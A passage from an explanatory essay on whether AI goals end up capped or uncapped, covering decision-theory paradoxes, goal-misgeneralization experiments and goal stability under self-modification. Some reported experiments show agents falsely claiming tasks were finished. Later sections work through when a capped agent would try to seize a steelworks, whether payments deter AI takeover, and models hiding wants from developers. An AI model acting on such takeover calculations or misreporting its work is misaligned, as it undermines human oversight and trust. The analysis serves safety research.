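Suppose the agent's makers settle all of these choices by defining exactly what a paperclip is, setting the discount to zero and letting every paperclip add 1. The uncapped agent can then rank any two gambles with finitely many possible results by comparing the average number of paperclips each would bring. But because there is no largest number of paperclips, a gamble can also have infinitely many possible results that get better without end, and for some of these gambles comparing averages no longer works.

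### A gamble with no fair price

The best-known case is the St. Petersburg gamble, which the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in the early eighteenth century. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In a paperclip version, the agent gets 2 paperclips if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and 2^k if on toss k. The chance of that is 2^−k, so each possible result adds 2^−k × 2^k = 1 to the expected number of paperclips. There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected number is infinite, although the agent always gets a finite number and half the time gets only two.

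An agent capped at 10,000 paperclips has no such difficulty. A first head on toss 13 yields 8,192 paperclips, and a later one yields at least 16,384, of which only 10,000 count. The first 13 possible results together add 13 to the expected utility. The chance that the first head comes later is 1 in 8,192, which adds 10,000/8,192, or about 1.2. The gamble is therefore worth about 14.2 to the capped agent, which would swap it for 15 paperclips. The levelling-off agent, with utility n/(n + 10,000), would swap it for 13.

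Making utility grow more slowly than the number of paperclips doesn't avoid the problem if utility still has no upper limit. An agent whose utility is the square root of n would swap the gamble for six paperclips, but if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, its expected utility is infinite again. Any utility function with no upper limit gives some series of prizes infinite expected utility.

If a gamble has infinite expected utility, so does the same gamble with one extra paperclip added, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of playing it. If every action open to the agent has some small chance of leading to such a gamble, then every action has infinite expected utility, and the calculation gives the agent no reason to make a paperclip rather than melt one down.

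*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) argues that adding infinite numbers to the scale wouldn't help. The gamble is worth more than n paperclips for any finite n, because a version that pays nothing after toss n is already worth n. But the gamble always pays a finite number, so anything worth more than every finite number of paperclips is also worth more than the gamble. No guaranteed amount is therefore worth exactly as much as the gamble.

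They also describe how someone with uncapped wants can lose money. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg gamble, plus $100. The ride costs $50, so the trip looks worthwhile. On the doorstep, Lin learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have turned back whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and she could have worked this out before leaving home. In another version, Lin foresees how she would react to some news and pays $50 to avoid hearing it.

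According to Russell and Isaacs, Lin breaks the rule that if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to a question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. Lin breaks this rule when the question has infinitely many possible answers. They argue that the usual reasons for accepting the rule when there are finitely many answers, such as that an agent shouldn't pay to avoid free information, apply just as well when there are infinitely many.

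### A lottery that is better than itself

A short proof reaches a similar conclusion without calculating any averages. It shows that three assumptions can't all be true:

1. If one lottery is better than another, the second isn't also better than the first (antisymmetry).
2. There is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. That is, the agent would give up any prize for an even chance of the next one and otherwise nothing (unbounded utilities).
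3. Replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better (dominance).

For the uncapped agent, the prizes can be 1, 3, 9, 27 paperclips and so on. It would give up 3 paperclips for an even chance of 9, since the toss is worth 4.5 on average. The first two columns of this table describe a lottery, and the third column shows the coin toss that replaces each prize.

| Prize | Chance before | What replaces the prize | Chance after |
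|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | A toss between 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | A toss between 0 and 3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | A toss between 0 and 9 | 1/8 |
| 9 | 1/16 | A toss between 0 and 27 | 1/16 |
| and so on | | | |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the chance of each prize hasn't changed. For example, the agent now gets 3 paperclips only if it would have won 1 before and then wins the toss, which has a chance of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The two lotteries are therefore the same, so the lottery would be better than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

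The capped agent escapes because the replacements eventually stop being improvements. One prize is 6,561 paperclips, and the next is 19,683, of which only 10,000 count. An even chance of the larger prize is worth 5,000, so the agent would rather keep the 6,561.

The conflict gets worse if outcomes can be endlessly bad as well as endlessly good. Suppose an agent gains 1 for every paperclip and loses 1 for every staple, and a lottery gives it 1 paperclip with probability 1/2, 3 staples with probability 1/4, 9 paperclips with probability 1/8, 27 staples with probability 1/16, and so on. These results contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and about −1.69 to the expected value. If the agent pairs the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair adds up to a negative number, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If it sets the first aside and pairs the second with the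 third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every pair adds up to a positive number, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

### Simple worlds with enormous payoffs

Nobody could sell the agent a real St. Petersburg ticket, because the seller would need an unlimited supply of paperclips. But if the agent favors simple theories of the world, its own beliefs already contain a gamble of this kind.

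The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved this for agents that resemble AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical maximizer, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The proof treats the world as an unknown function that takes a number representing an action and returns a number representing an outcome. The agent has already tried some inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. These probabilities may shrink as the functions' programs get longer, as they do under a simplicity prior, but each must stay above some positive amount that a computer could calculate for that program.

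The proof then compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast payoffs grow. List all programs in order, and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for some input the agent hasn't tried. No computable function can stay above B. If one did, a program could find its own place p in the list and return the function's value at p. That value would be larger than B(p), but B(p) is by definition at least as large as anything the first p programs return. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The odds against each program grow only at a computable rate, so in infinitely many possible worlds the payoff is larger than the odds against it. Each of these worlds adds at least 1 to the sum, or subtracts at least 1 if the payoff is bad, so the sum never converges.

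Short descriptions matter here because they can specify enormous payoffs. In the language with powers used earlier to compare description lengths, a googolplex takes only 32 bits. As a rough example, suppose a theory holds that physics is just as the agent has found it, except that pressing a certain button creates a googolplex paperclips. Even if the exception took a million extra bits to state, that would reduce the theory's probability by a factor of only about 10^301,030, which is negligible beside a payoff of 10^(10^100). Other buttons could have the same effect in other theories, and some short programs return numbers far larger than a googolplex.

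Further experiments don't remove the problem, because after any finite number of tests, there are still programs that match every result so far and return something enormous next time. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes forever. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined.

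De Blanc concludes that, under such a prior, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The capped goal meets this condition because its utility cannot exceed 10,000 under any theory of the world. The levelling-off goal also meets it, but the uncapped goal does not.

This is a problem for anyone who prefers the uncapped goal because it is simple. A simplicity prior over goals favors leaving out the cap, but that goal is useless for choosing between actions if the agent also has a simplicity prior over worlds, which is the standard choice for an ideal reasoner. The two priors are about different things, so an agent could have one without the other. But someone who thinks an intelligent agent would favor short descriptions in general can't easily appeal to the first prior and ignore the second.

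De Blanc lists several ways out. The simplest, he suggests, may be to bound the utility function. Another is to consider fewer possible worlds. The 2009 proof also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to a person caring about their perceptions of their family rather than about their family. An agent that cared about actual paperclips wouldn't fit that assumption, but its expected utilities might still not be finite. The last option is an uncomputable utility function. For instance, if the utility of a stream of perceptions is its description length, utility is unbounded but expected utility is finite, because a longer description makes a stream both higher in utility and less probable. The number of paperclips isn't tied to probability in this way.

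### A button that is always better to press later

Even an agent with no uncertainty can lack a best plan when there is no largest amount. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions other than a sum of rewards, and they warn that some of these have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent can take a particular action at any step, but only the first time counts. Taking it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, without discounting. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, acting at step 100 earns 0.99, and never acting earns nothing. The agent should act at some point, but waiting one more step before acting always earns more, so no plan is best.

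The utility here never goes above 1, so bounded goals can have this problem too. It arises because the utility keeps rising toward a value it never reaches, but is zero if the agent waits forever. Wyeth and Hutter rule this out by requiring utility to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of the agent's history must determine its utility almost exactly.

To adapt the example to paperclips, suppose a machine will run once, when the agent presses its button, and will make as many paperclips as the number of steps the agent has waited. The uncapped agent and the levelling-off agent always gain by waiting another step. The capped agent can press the button at step 10,000 and get everything it wants, which gives a cap one advantage here over a function that is merely bounded.

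The levelling-off agent is still better off than the uncapped one, because it can come close to the best possible result. By pressing at step one million, it gets about 99 percent of the utility it could ever get. No step comes close for the uncapped agent, since waiting a thousand times as long would always be a thousand times as good. A discount would give the uncapped agent a stopping point. If each step multiplies the value of a paperclip by 0.99, the best time to press is around step 100. But then the 0.99 determines when the agent stops, much as the number in the cap did.

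### Ways to keep the uncapped goal

One defense of unbounded utility is that a theory of choice should serve an agent's goals, not change them. Someone may love life so much that no finite lifespan would be enough. If the theory can't handle that person's preferences, the defender says, we should look for a better theory rather than expect the person to change.

The St. Petersburg gamble doesn't prove that very large numbers of paperclips are worthless, so it is fair to reply that the uncapped agent should find a better theory rather than change its goal. But the same reply works equally well for the capped agent. If an agent needn't change its goal to suit a theory, it needn't give up a cap because the uncapped goal is neater under some theory. The uncapped agent also still has to choose what to do, and deciding to find a better theory doesn't give it a way to choose.

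Another defense of unbounded utility is that some of the arguments against it depend on unrealistic assumptions. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which argues for bounded utility functions, concedes that one such argument, by the philosopher Vann McGee, assumes an infinite sequence of bets that nobody would have time to make. This defense doesn't apply to Lin's loss, which required only one trip across town.

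A more promising approach is to have the agent consider only gambles with finitely many possible results. Each gamble's expected number of paperclips is then finite, and the lottery that was better than itself never arises. But it isn't clear that the agent can choose its own uncertainty. Russell and Isaacs point out that before you look out of a window, you have no finite list of everything you might see. An agent deciding whether to build a second machine also has to allow for the gambles that machine might face. If there are infinitely many of these, with prizes that grow without limit, the first decision may have infinitely many possible results even if each later one has only a few.

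The agent could instead admit infinitely many results but give the huge ones probabilities that fall quickly enough to keep the expected number of paperclips finite. In the St. Petersburg gamble, the chance of winning 2^k paperclips halves each time the prize doubles, which is too slow. If the chance instead falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so that the chance of 2^k paperclips is 3 × 4^−k, the expected number is exactly 3. An agent whose beliefs always worked like this could have an uncapped goal and finite expected utilities.

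But de Blanc's theorem shows that a simplicity prior doesn't impose this penalty, so somebody would have to add it. The rate at which probabilities fall would then be one more adjustable number. The penalty would also make the agent's beliefs depend on what it wants. A paperclip maximizer would be especially skeptical of theories in which it could make a vast number of paperclips, and a staple maximizer with the same evidence would be skeptical of different theories. And the agent might refuse to believe in a large opportunity even after seeing very good evidence for it.

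The last defense is that no agent will ever have more paperclips than there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80. If the prizes are limited to that number, the St. Petersburg gamble is worth about 267 paperclips instead of infinitely many, which looks sensible.

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) considers the same reply from people who want to maximize total well-being and finds it inadequate. The universe may be infinite, and an agent that gives this even a tiny probability has to decide how to handle that possibility. For the paperclip agent, a one-in-a-googol chance that a St. Petersburg gamble is genuine makes the expected number of paperclips infinite again. A very high limit also leaves the agent open to what Bostrom calls Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a small payment. Suppose a stranger offers 10^80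 paperclips for all of the agent's steel, and the agent thinks there is one chance in 10^50 that the offer is honest. The offer is then worth 10^30 paperclips on average, so the uncapped agent hands over the steel, while the capped agent values the same offer at 10^−46 of a paperclip.

### What a bounded utility function costs

Bounded utility functions have serious problems of their own, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the chance by 0.1 percent. Every swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night holding a ticket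 for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects must have one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of something large enough is better than any sure thing, however good. Under a timid theory, there are some cases in which no gain, however large, justifies a tiny extra risk. Under a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

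If the devil starts with one paperclip instead of one year, three of the agents behave as follows.

| Agent | Last swap it accepts | Paperclips on its ticket | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | The 50,000th | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |
| Levelling-off | The 7th | 10 million | About 99.3 percent |
| Capped | The 4th | 10,000 | About 99.6 percent |

The uncapped agent is almost certain to end up with nothing. (If it were sure that it could never have more than 10^80 paperclips, it would stop after 80 swaps, with a 92 percent chance of getting its paperclips.) The two timid agents do much better here, but Beckstead and Thomas give examples in which timidity looks worse. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit of how good your life could be. You might then prefer a coin toss between ten billion happy years and an hour of misery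 to one between 10^80 happy years and an hour and a second of misery. The additional happy years would add too little value to make up for an equal chance of one more second of misery.

Timid theories also make the value of an action depend on things it can't affect. If a great many good lives have already existed in a distant galaxy, total value may be close to its limit, and helping people here would add almost nothing. The capped agent has this feature in an extreme form if its goal counts paperclips in other galaxies.

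A bounded function doesn't protect an agent from long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If value is bounded and the past was as good as it seems, helping everyone alive adds very little, so it may be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy is real. Similarly, suppose a capped agent is 99.9 percent sure that its warehouse holds ten thousand paperclips and thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the warehouse is empty. It would rather have ten more paperclips if the warehouse is empty than a million more if it is full. Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips for the same reason.

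Kosonen adds that people who think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and who use a bounded utility function to handle risk, will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. For example, suppose 10,000 people can each have a well-being of 1 for certain, or a single coin toss can decide whether they all get 2.2 or all get 0. If each person's prospects are as good as their expected well-being, the toss is better for everyone, because it gives each person an expected 1.1. But under the bounded utility function W/(W + 10,000), where W is total well-being, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the toss has an expected utility of only about 0.34, so the function favors the option that is worse for everyone.

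These objections are strong against a limit on the value of lives, which is the kind of value both works mainly discuss, but weaker against a limit on paperclips. Nothing is better or worse for a paperclip, so no paperclip loses out when the agent turns down a gamble. Refusing a tiny risk for a vast gain also seems wrong only if the gain is vast by the agent's own standards. A capped agent that refuses to risk its ten thousand paperclips for a googolplex isn't passing up anything it wants.

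An agent can avoid both recklessness and a limit on utility by ignoring very small probabilities. Kosonen reports several proposed cutoffs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk reasonable people don't worry about. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the right figure can differ from person to person. If the uncapped agent ignores every result less likely than the cutoff, the St. Petersburg gamble is worth 13, 17 or 50 paperclips, respectively. The agent no longer needs a cap on paperclips, but it needs a probability cutoff, which is at least as hard to defend as a cap.

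### The number comes back

The levelling-off goal, n/(n + k), has its own unexplained number, k, which is how many paperclips it takes to get halfway to the ceiling. Any bounded function that starts at zero and rises toward a ceiling has such a number, because it must pass the halfway point somewhere.

Someone could try to hide the number by setting k to 1, which gives the neat formula n/(n + 1). But the first paperclip would then give the agent half of all the utility it could ever have, and the agent would prefer that one paperclip to an even chance of a million. Most people would find this stranger than stopping at ten thousand.

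An agent can avoid Lin's troubles without a utility function that is bounded in the ordinary sense. Russell and Isaacs show that it must instead avoid an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last. For example, an agent could care about paperclips only up to some limit and treat the existence of a single staple as infinitely better than any number of paperclips. This doesn't help the uncapped goal, because its paperclips provide such a series.

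So the uncapped goal may not be as simple as its formula, even though "as many paperclips as possible" leaves out the region named in "as many as possible in our lightcone". A goal that conflicts with the usual rules of rational choice may need extra instructions once the agent thinks it through, such as which gambles to ignore, how quickly probabilities must fall as payoffs rise, or what to do when two options are both infinitely good. The cap added 32 bits in the first of the languages compared earlier, and any of these instructions could easily add as many. It is debatable whether they belong to the goal or to the agent's method of choosing, but an agent with a capped goal doesn't need them in either place.

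The case for a bounded function doesn't show that the goal should be capped. An agent that gave up the uncapped goal because of these paradoxes could adopt the levelling-off goal instead, and it would still want every paperclip it could make.

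## Which goals training favours when the evidence fits both

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that it earns more reward. They don't write a utility function into it. Any goals it has come from that training, so showing that one goal is more coherent than another doesn't establish which one it will have.

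Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per paperclip, and no training run supplies steel for more than 10,000. An agent whose goal is capped at 10,000 paperclips and one with no cap would then make the same number and earn the same reward in every run. Which goal the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some of the rules that fit its training rather than others.

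When an agent has enough steel to exceed the cap, the reward determines which goal training favours. If a run has steel for 20,000 paperclips and the reward stops rising at 10,000, a maximizer makes 20,000 and gets the same reward as an agent that stops at 10,000. Training favours the capped goal only if making the extra paperclips lowers the agent's total reward, for example through a deduction for wasted steel or time lost from other rewarded work. If the reward keeps rising after 10,000, training favours the uncapped goal.

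The runs that break the tie must also be common enough to affect which agent training produces. Suppose each run gets a score from 0 to 1, one run in a thousand has spare steel, and using the spare steel reduces the score from 1 to 0. The maximizer then averages 0.999 and the capped agent 1. If training ends once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it could end with either agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The theorem shows that an agent with the wrong goal can score well enough for training to end, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent, because the theorem leaves out inductive bias.

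### Keys that open no chests

In the closest experiment to this tie, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game set in mazes with keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. With k keys and c chests, it could open at most min(k, c) chests, so any keys beyond c were useless. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, which made every key useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

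In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

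This is some evidence that an agent will treat more as better when training leaves the question open. But to stop at the right moment, the agent would have had to compare its keys with the remaining chests, which training never required, so the test didn't compare having no cap with having a fixed cap like ten thousand. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that keys may have been easier to learn to pursue because they were a more frequent sign of progress than opened chests. And each maze held a limited number of keys, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would ever have stopped collecting them.

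Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar game in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of mazes with surplus keys from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under standard training, agents put too much effort into keys until that share reached about 1 in 10. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal even when its training contains some evidence against it.

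In other games, agents needed less evidence. In CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to run right and mostly ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, in which spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough to teach an agent to find them anywhere.

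Developers can also search for situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program to pick mazes in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. In mazes with keys and chests, this worked well when the program could calculate the best score. One version that had to estimate it from earlier attempts did worse than standard training, because agents rarely got high scores by chance when there were few chests. The best score under a paperclip cap is easy to calculate, so this method might work well there, provided the developers know they want a cap.

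### What is simple for a network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured inductive bias more directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used small networks that answer yes or no to each string of seven binary digits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible sets of answers. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded its answers each time. The probability of a set of answers fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity, estimated from how well the list of 128 answers compresses. This bias is much like the simplicity prior used earlier to compare goals, although nobody programmed it into the networks.

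They then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a strong bias toward simplicity did well when the correct answers followed a simple pattern. Larger random starting weights weakened the bias, and networks that started with them did much worse on simple patterns. These networks also tended to learn something more complicated than the correct pattern, whereas the strongly biased networks tended to learn something simpler. Mingard and colleagues saw similar effects in networks that classify images, using a different measure of complexity.

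Suppose one of these networks reads the number of paperclips, from 0 to 127, as seven binary digits and answers whether to make another. The uncapped goal corresponds to 128 yeses, while a cap at 100 corresponds to 100 yeses followed by 28 noes, which compresses slightly less well. If training includes only numbers below 100, where the right answer is always yes, a network that favors simple patterns will probably answer yes to the remaining 28 too. This supports the objector only as a prediction about how a network extends a pattern, because these networks sort strings and have no goals. Mingard and colleagues also think that large language models probably succeed in large part because of biases from the training process, beyond the bias they measured at the start of training.

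The goal that is shortest to write is also not always the simplest for a network. In decimal notation, 100 looks rounder than 64. But a network that reads binary digits could apply a cap at 64 by checking only the first digit, while it would have to combine several digits to apply a cap at 100.

Which goal training favours also depends on the network's building blocks. A common one, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Given 10,000 − n, a single unit outputs how many paperclips are missing, and zero once there are ten thousand. Minimizing that output is the capped goal. The uncapped goal also takes one unit, which outputs n. The cap adds 32 bits in the first language used earlier, but here it only requires a different setting of the same unit.

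Many of Mingard and colleagues' networks used tanh units instead, whose output levels off as the input grows. A network that adds up a fixed number of these outputs has a ceiling, so it can't represent a utility of n for every n, however closely it matches n during training. Its utility estimate would eventually level off even if nobody intended a cap. An agent using this network might still make paperclips without end, because a rule such as "always make another" doesn't require the network to represent n.

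Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently generalizing from colour rather than shape. The length of a description in English wouldn't have predicted this bias, since "yellow" is no shorter than "line".

It can even be unclear which part of a network contains the goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how well the agent was doing. The second part gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall near the coin's usual place. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Similarly, a paperclip agent's estimates might stop rising at ten thousand paperclips while the part that chooses actions keeps choosing to make more. Its behavior alone wouldn't show whether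 its goal was capped.

### Language models with a target to keep

Language models usually receive a task in words, so researchers can test how well they keep to a limit without training them on it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps. At each step the quantity changed by a random amount between −5 and 3, and the model chose how much to add. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. Each model did ten runs, and with a single target both mostly succeeded.

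When the models had to keep two quantities near independent targets, they sometimes pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb to 227 above its target. In another, it added more and more to one quantity. Near the end, it added 325 units in a single step, when the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. That step earned 325 points for the units added but lost about 110,000 in penalties, so it made no sense as a way to maximize points.

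Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway maximizer, but they also list other explanations, such as the models copying their own recent actions. Some of the published runs fit that explanation better. In the run that ended almost 11,000 too high, each addition was often exactly five larger than the last. In the run that ended 227 too high, the model added 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 3 over eight steps, when the quantity was already more than 200 above its target. A maximizer would have no reason to make its additions steadily smaller. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* proposes that models increasingly follow the pattern of their recent actions instead of their instructions, but leaves open why this happens only when there are several objectives. The paper gives examples rather than overall failure rates, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

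Newer agents often fail in the opposite direction. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a set number of items in software projects, and an outside program checked each item. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of the nine that required 100 in each test condition. In the wider set of tests, agents submitted the same item twice, stopped early or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. The test counts any run with at least the required number as a success, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would go too far.

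Telling an agent to maximize doesn't guarantee that it will. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents had to earn as much profit as possible for an imaginary hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal well under pressure. But after reading a record of weaker agents drifting from it, they often drifted too.

In all three experiments, the agents received their goals as instructions, so a model may have ignored a limit because it lost track of the task, or obeyed it because it wanted only to do as it was told. None of the experiments discussed here compares capped with uncapped terminal goals. A direct test would train many agents with enough steel for at most ten thousand paperclips, then give them much more steel and impose a small penalty for each extra paperclip. That test would still measure behavior, and researchers would have to rule out that an agent was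 merely continuing a habit.

### One uncapped want among many

An AI system may not end up with a single goal. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a large, messy collection of wants, and argue that the more wants it has, the more likely at least one is insatiable.

To test whether one such want is enough even when it is weak, suppose an agent's utility is min(n, 10,000) + 0.001 × m, where n is the number of paperclips and m is the number of staples. A staple is worth a thousandth as much as one of the first 10,000 paperclips. If each item takes one gram of steel, the agent uses its steel as follows.

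| Steel | Paperclips | Staples | Utility from paperclips | Utility from staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilograms | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 10 kilograms | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 metric ton | 10,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 990 |
| 1,000 metric tons | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 10,000 | 999,990 |

When the agent has a ton of steel, staples take 99 percent of it but provide less than a tenth of the agent's utility. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that once the agent has its paperclips, only the staples affect what it does with more steel. Making staples a thousand times less valuable would change only the last column of the table.

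Their conclusion depends on the agent valuing paperclips and staples separately and adding the values together. If the agent instead wanted matching sets of one paperclip and one staple, up to ten thousand sets, staples would stop being useful at ten thousand as well. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give the example of shoes, where extra right shoes are worth almost nothing without left ones.

The chance that an agent has at least one uncapped want depends on how many wants it has and whether they are independent. If each want had an independent 1 percent chance of being uncapped, an agent with ten wants would have about a 10 percent chance of having at least one, and an agent with a hundred would have about a 63 percent chance. But an agent's wants come from the same training and the same network, so they may not be independent. If something about training tends to produce limited wants, adding more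 wants would raise the risk by less.

Redwood Research is more hopeful about what the collection might contain. A high score on the current task is its leading candidate for an unintended want that is easy to satisfy. Developers could satisfy it by recording the score without letting it affect the model they use. This want can have a natural cap, because many tasks have a maximum score. It would no longer be easy to satisfy if the AI wanted scores only as a way to gain lasting power.

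Redwood Research also proposes a way to find out how much an AI would need. Developers would look for a payment that the AI finds about as attractive as a 99 percent chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most. They would then make that payment for every task as long as they hadn't caught the AI undermining their control. In theory, an AI that wanted only cheap things would try to seize control only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it were 90 percent confident, it would need a chance of success above about 89 percent.

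Redwood Research accepts that an AI with an uncapped want could behave quite differently. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10 percent is ambitious, then once the 90 percent is satisfied, the ambitious part largely determines what the AI does, as in the table. But Redwood Research adds that the easily satisfied wants still make the AI more afraid of being caught, because it would lose its payments.

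The agent's capped want for paperclips makes it afraid to attempt small thefts, but not large ones. Suppose it has ten thousand paperclips and no staples, and could try to seize a steelworks with a 90 percent chance of success, losing everything if it failed. The attempt would lower its expected utility from paperclips by 1,000 units, and each staple it could make would add 0.0009 on average. It should therefore try if the steelworks could supply more than about 1.1 million staples, or 1.1 metric tons of them.

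If the staple term instead levels off and can never add more than 500, the agent still wants every staple it can get, so it is insatiable in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. But even a steelworks of unlimited size wouldn't justify the attempt, because 90 percent of 10,500 is less than 10,000. The agent would need a chance of success above about 95 percent. So an insatiable agent with bounded utility can be quite easy to deter while its position is weak.

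Neither argument gives much reassurance about a very powerful AI. Redwood Research says that payments won't work indefinitely, and that an AI far more powerful than humanity might take control anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI whose goal can be satisfied may still want a great deal. One that wanted the resources of a few solar systems would have a capped goal, but it would still take Earth's resources first.

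It is harder to establish what current AI systems want. A Redwood Research author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials, it reluctantly accepted a donation to charity. Redwood Research notes that a model might hide such wants if it expected its developers to disapprove.

Training could also change how much is enough to satisfy an AI. Redwood Research worries that a well-paid AI might stop trying hard, and suggests a little further training to restore its effort. But it warns that the AI could respond to this training much as people get used to good fortune, so that no cheap payment would satisfy it.

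## Whether a reflecting agent would remove its cap

An agent's goal could also change after training if the agent becomes able to study and rewrite its own code. Suppose its goal is capped at ten thousand paperclips. One reason to expect it to remove the cap is that the uncapped goal looks simpler. Simplicity could influence the agent in three different ways.

Simplicity could be evidence about the goal the agent already has. An agent that can't read its own goal directly might assume, as an outside observer might, that the goal is probably simple. If it concluded that its goal had never had a cap, it would make more paperclips without having changed its goal.

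The agent might instead value simplicity, and be willing to give up some of what it wants now to make its goals neater and more general.

The goal could also get simpler without the agent deciding to change it. A smarter agent may find shorter ways to store what it knows, and its goal might shrink along with everything else.

### An agent that knows its goal

None of this applies to an agent that is sure its goal is capped and cares only about paperclips. Suppose it expects to be offered a choice between 10,000 paperclips for certain and a coin toss that yields either a billion or none. Before choosing, it can keep its cap or turn itself into an uncapped successor.

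| Who faces the offer | Value of the certain 10,000 | Value of the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capped agent | 10,000 | 5,000 | The certain 10,000 |
| Its uncapped successor | 10,000 | 500 million | The coin toss |

The successor would take the toss, which is worth only 5,000 by the agent's present goal. Removing the cap would therefore leave the agent 5,000 worse off by that goal. The figure of 500 million is no reason to change, because it comes from a goal the agent doesn't have.

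Häggström's point that an agent judges a new goal by its current one has been proved for idealized agents. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that such an agent won't choose to modify its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain, because a change without one wouldn't be worth the effort.

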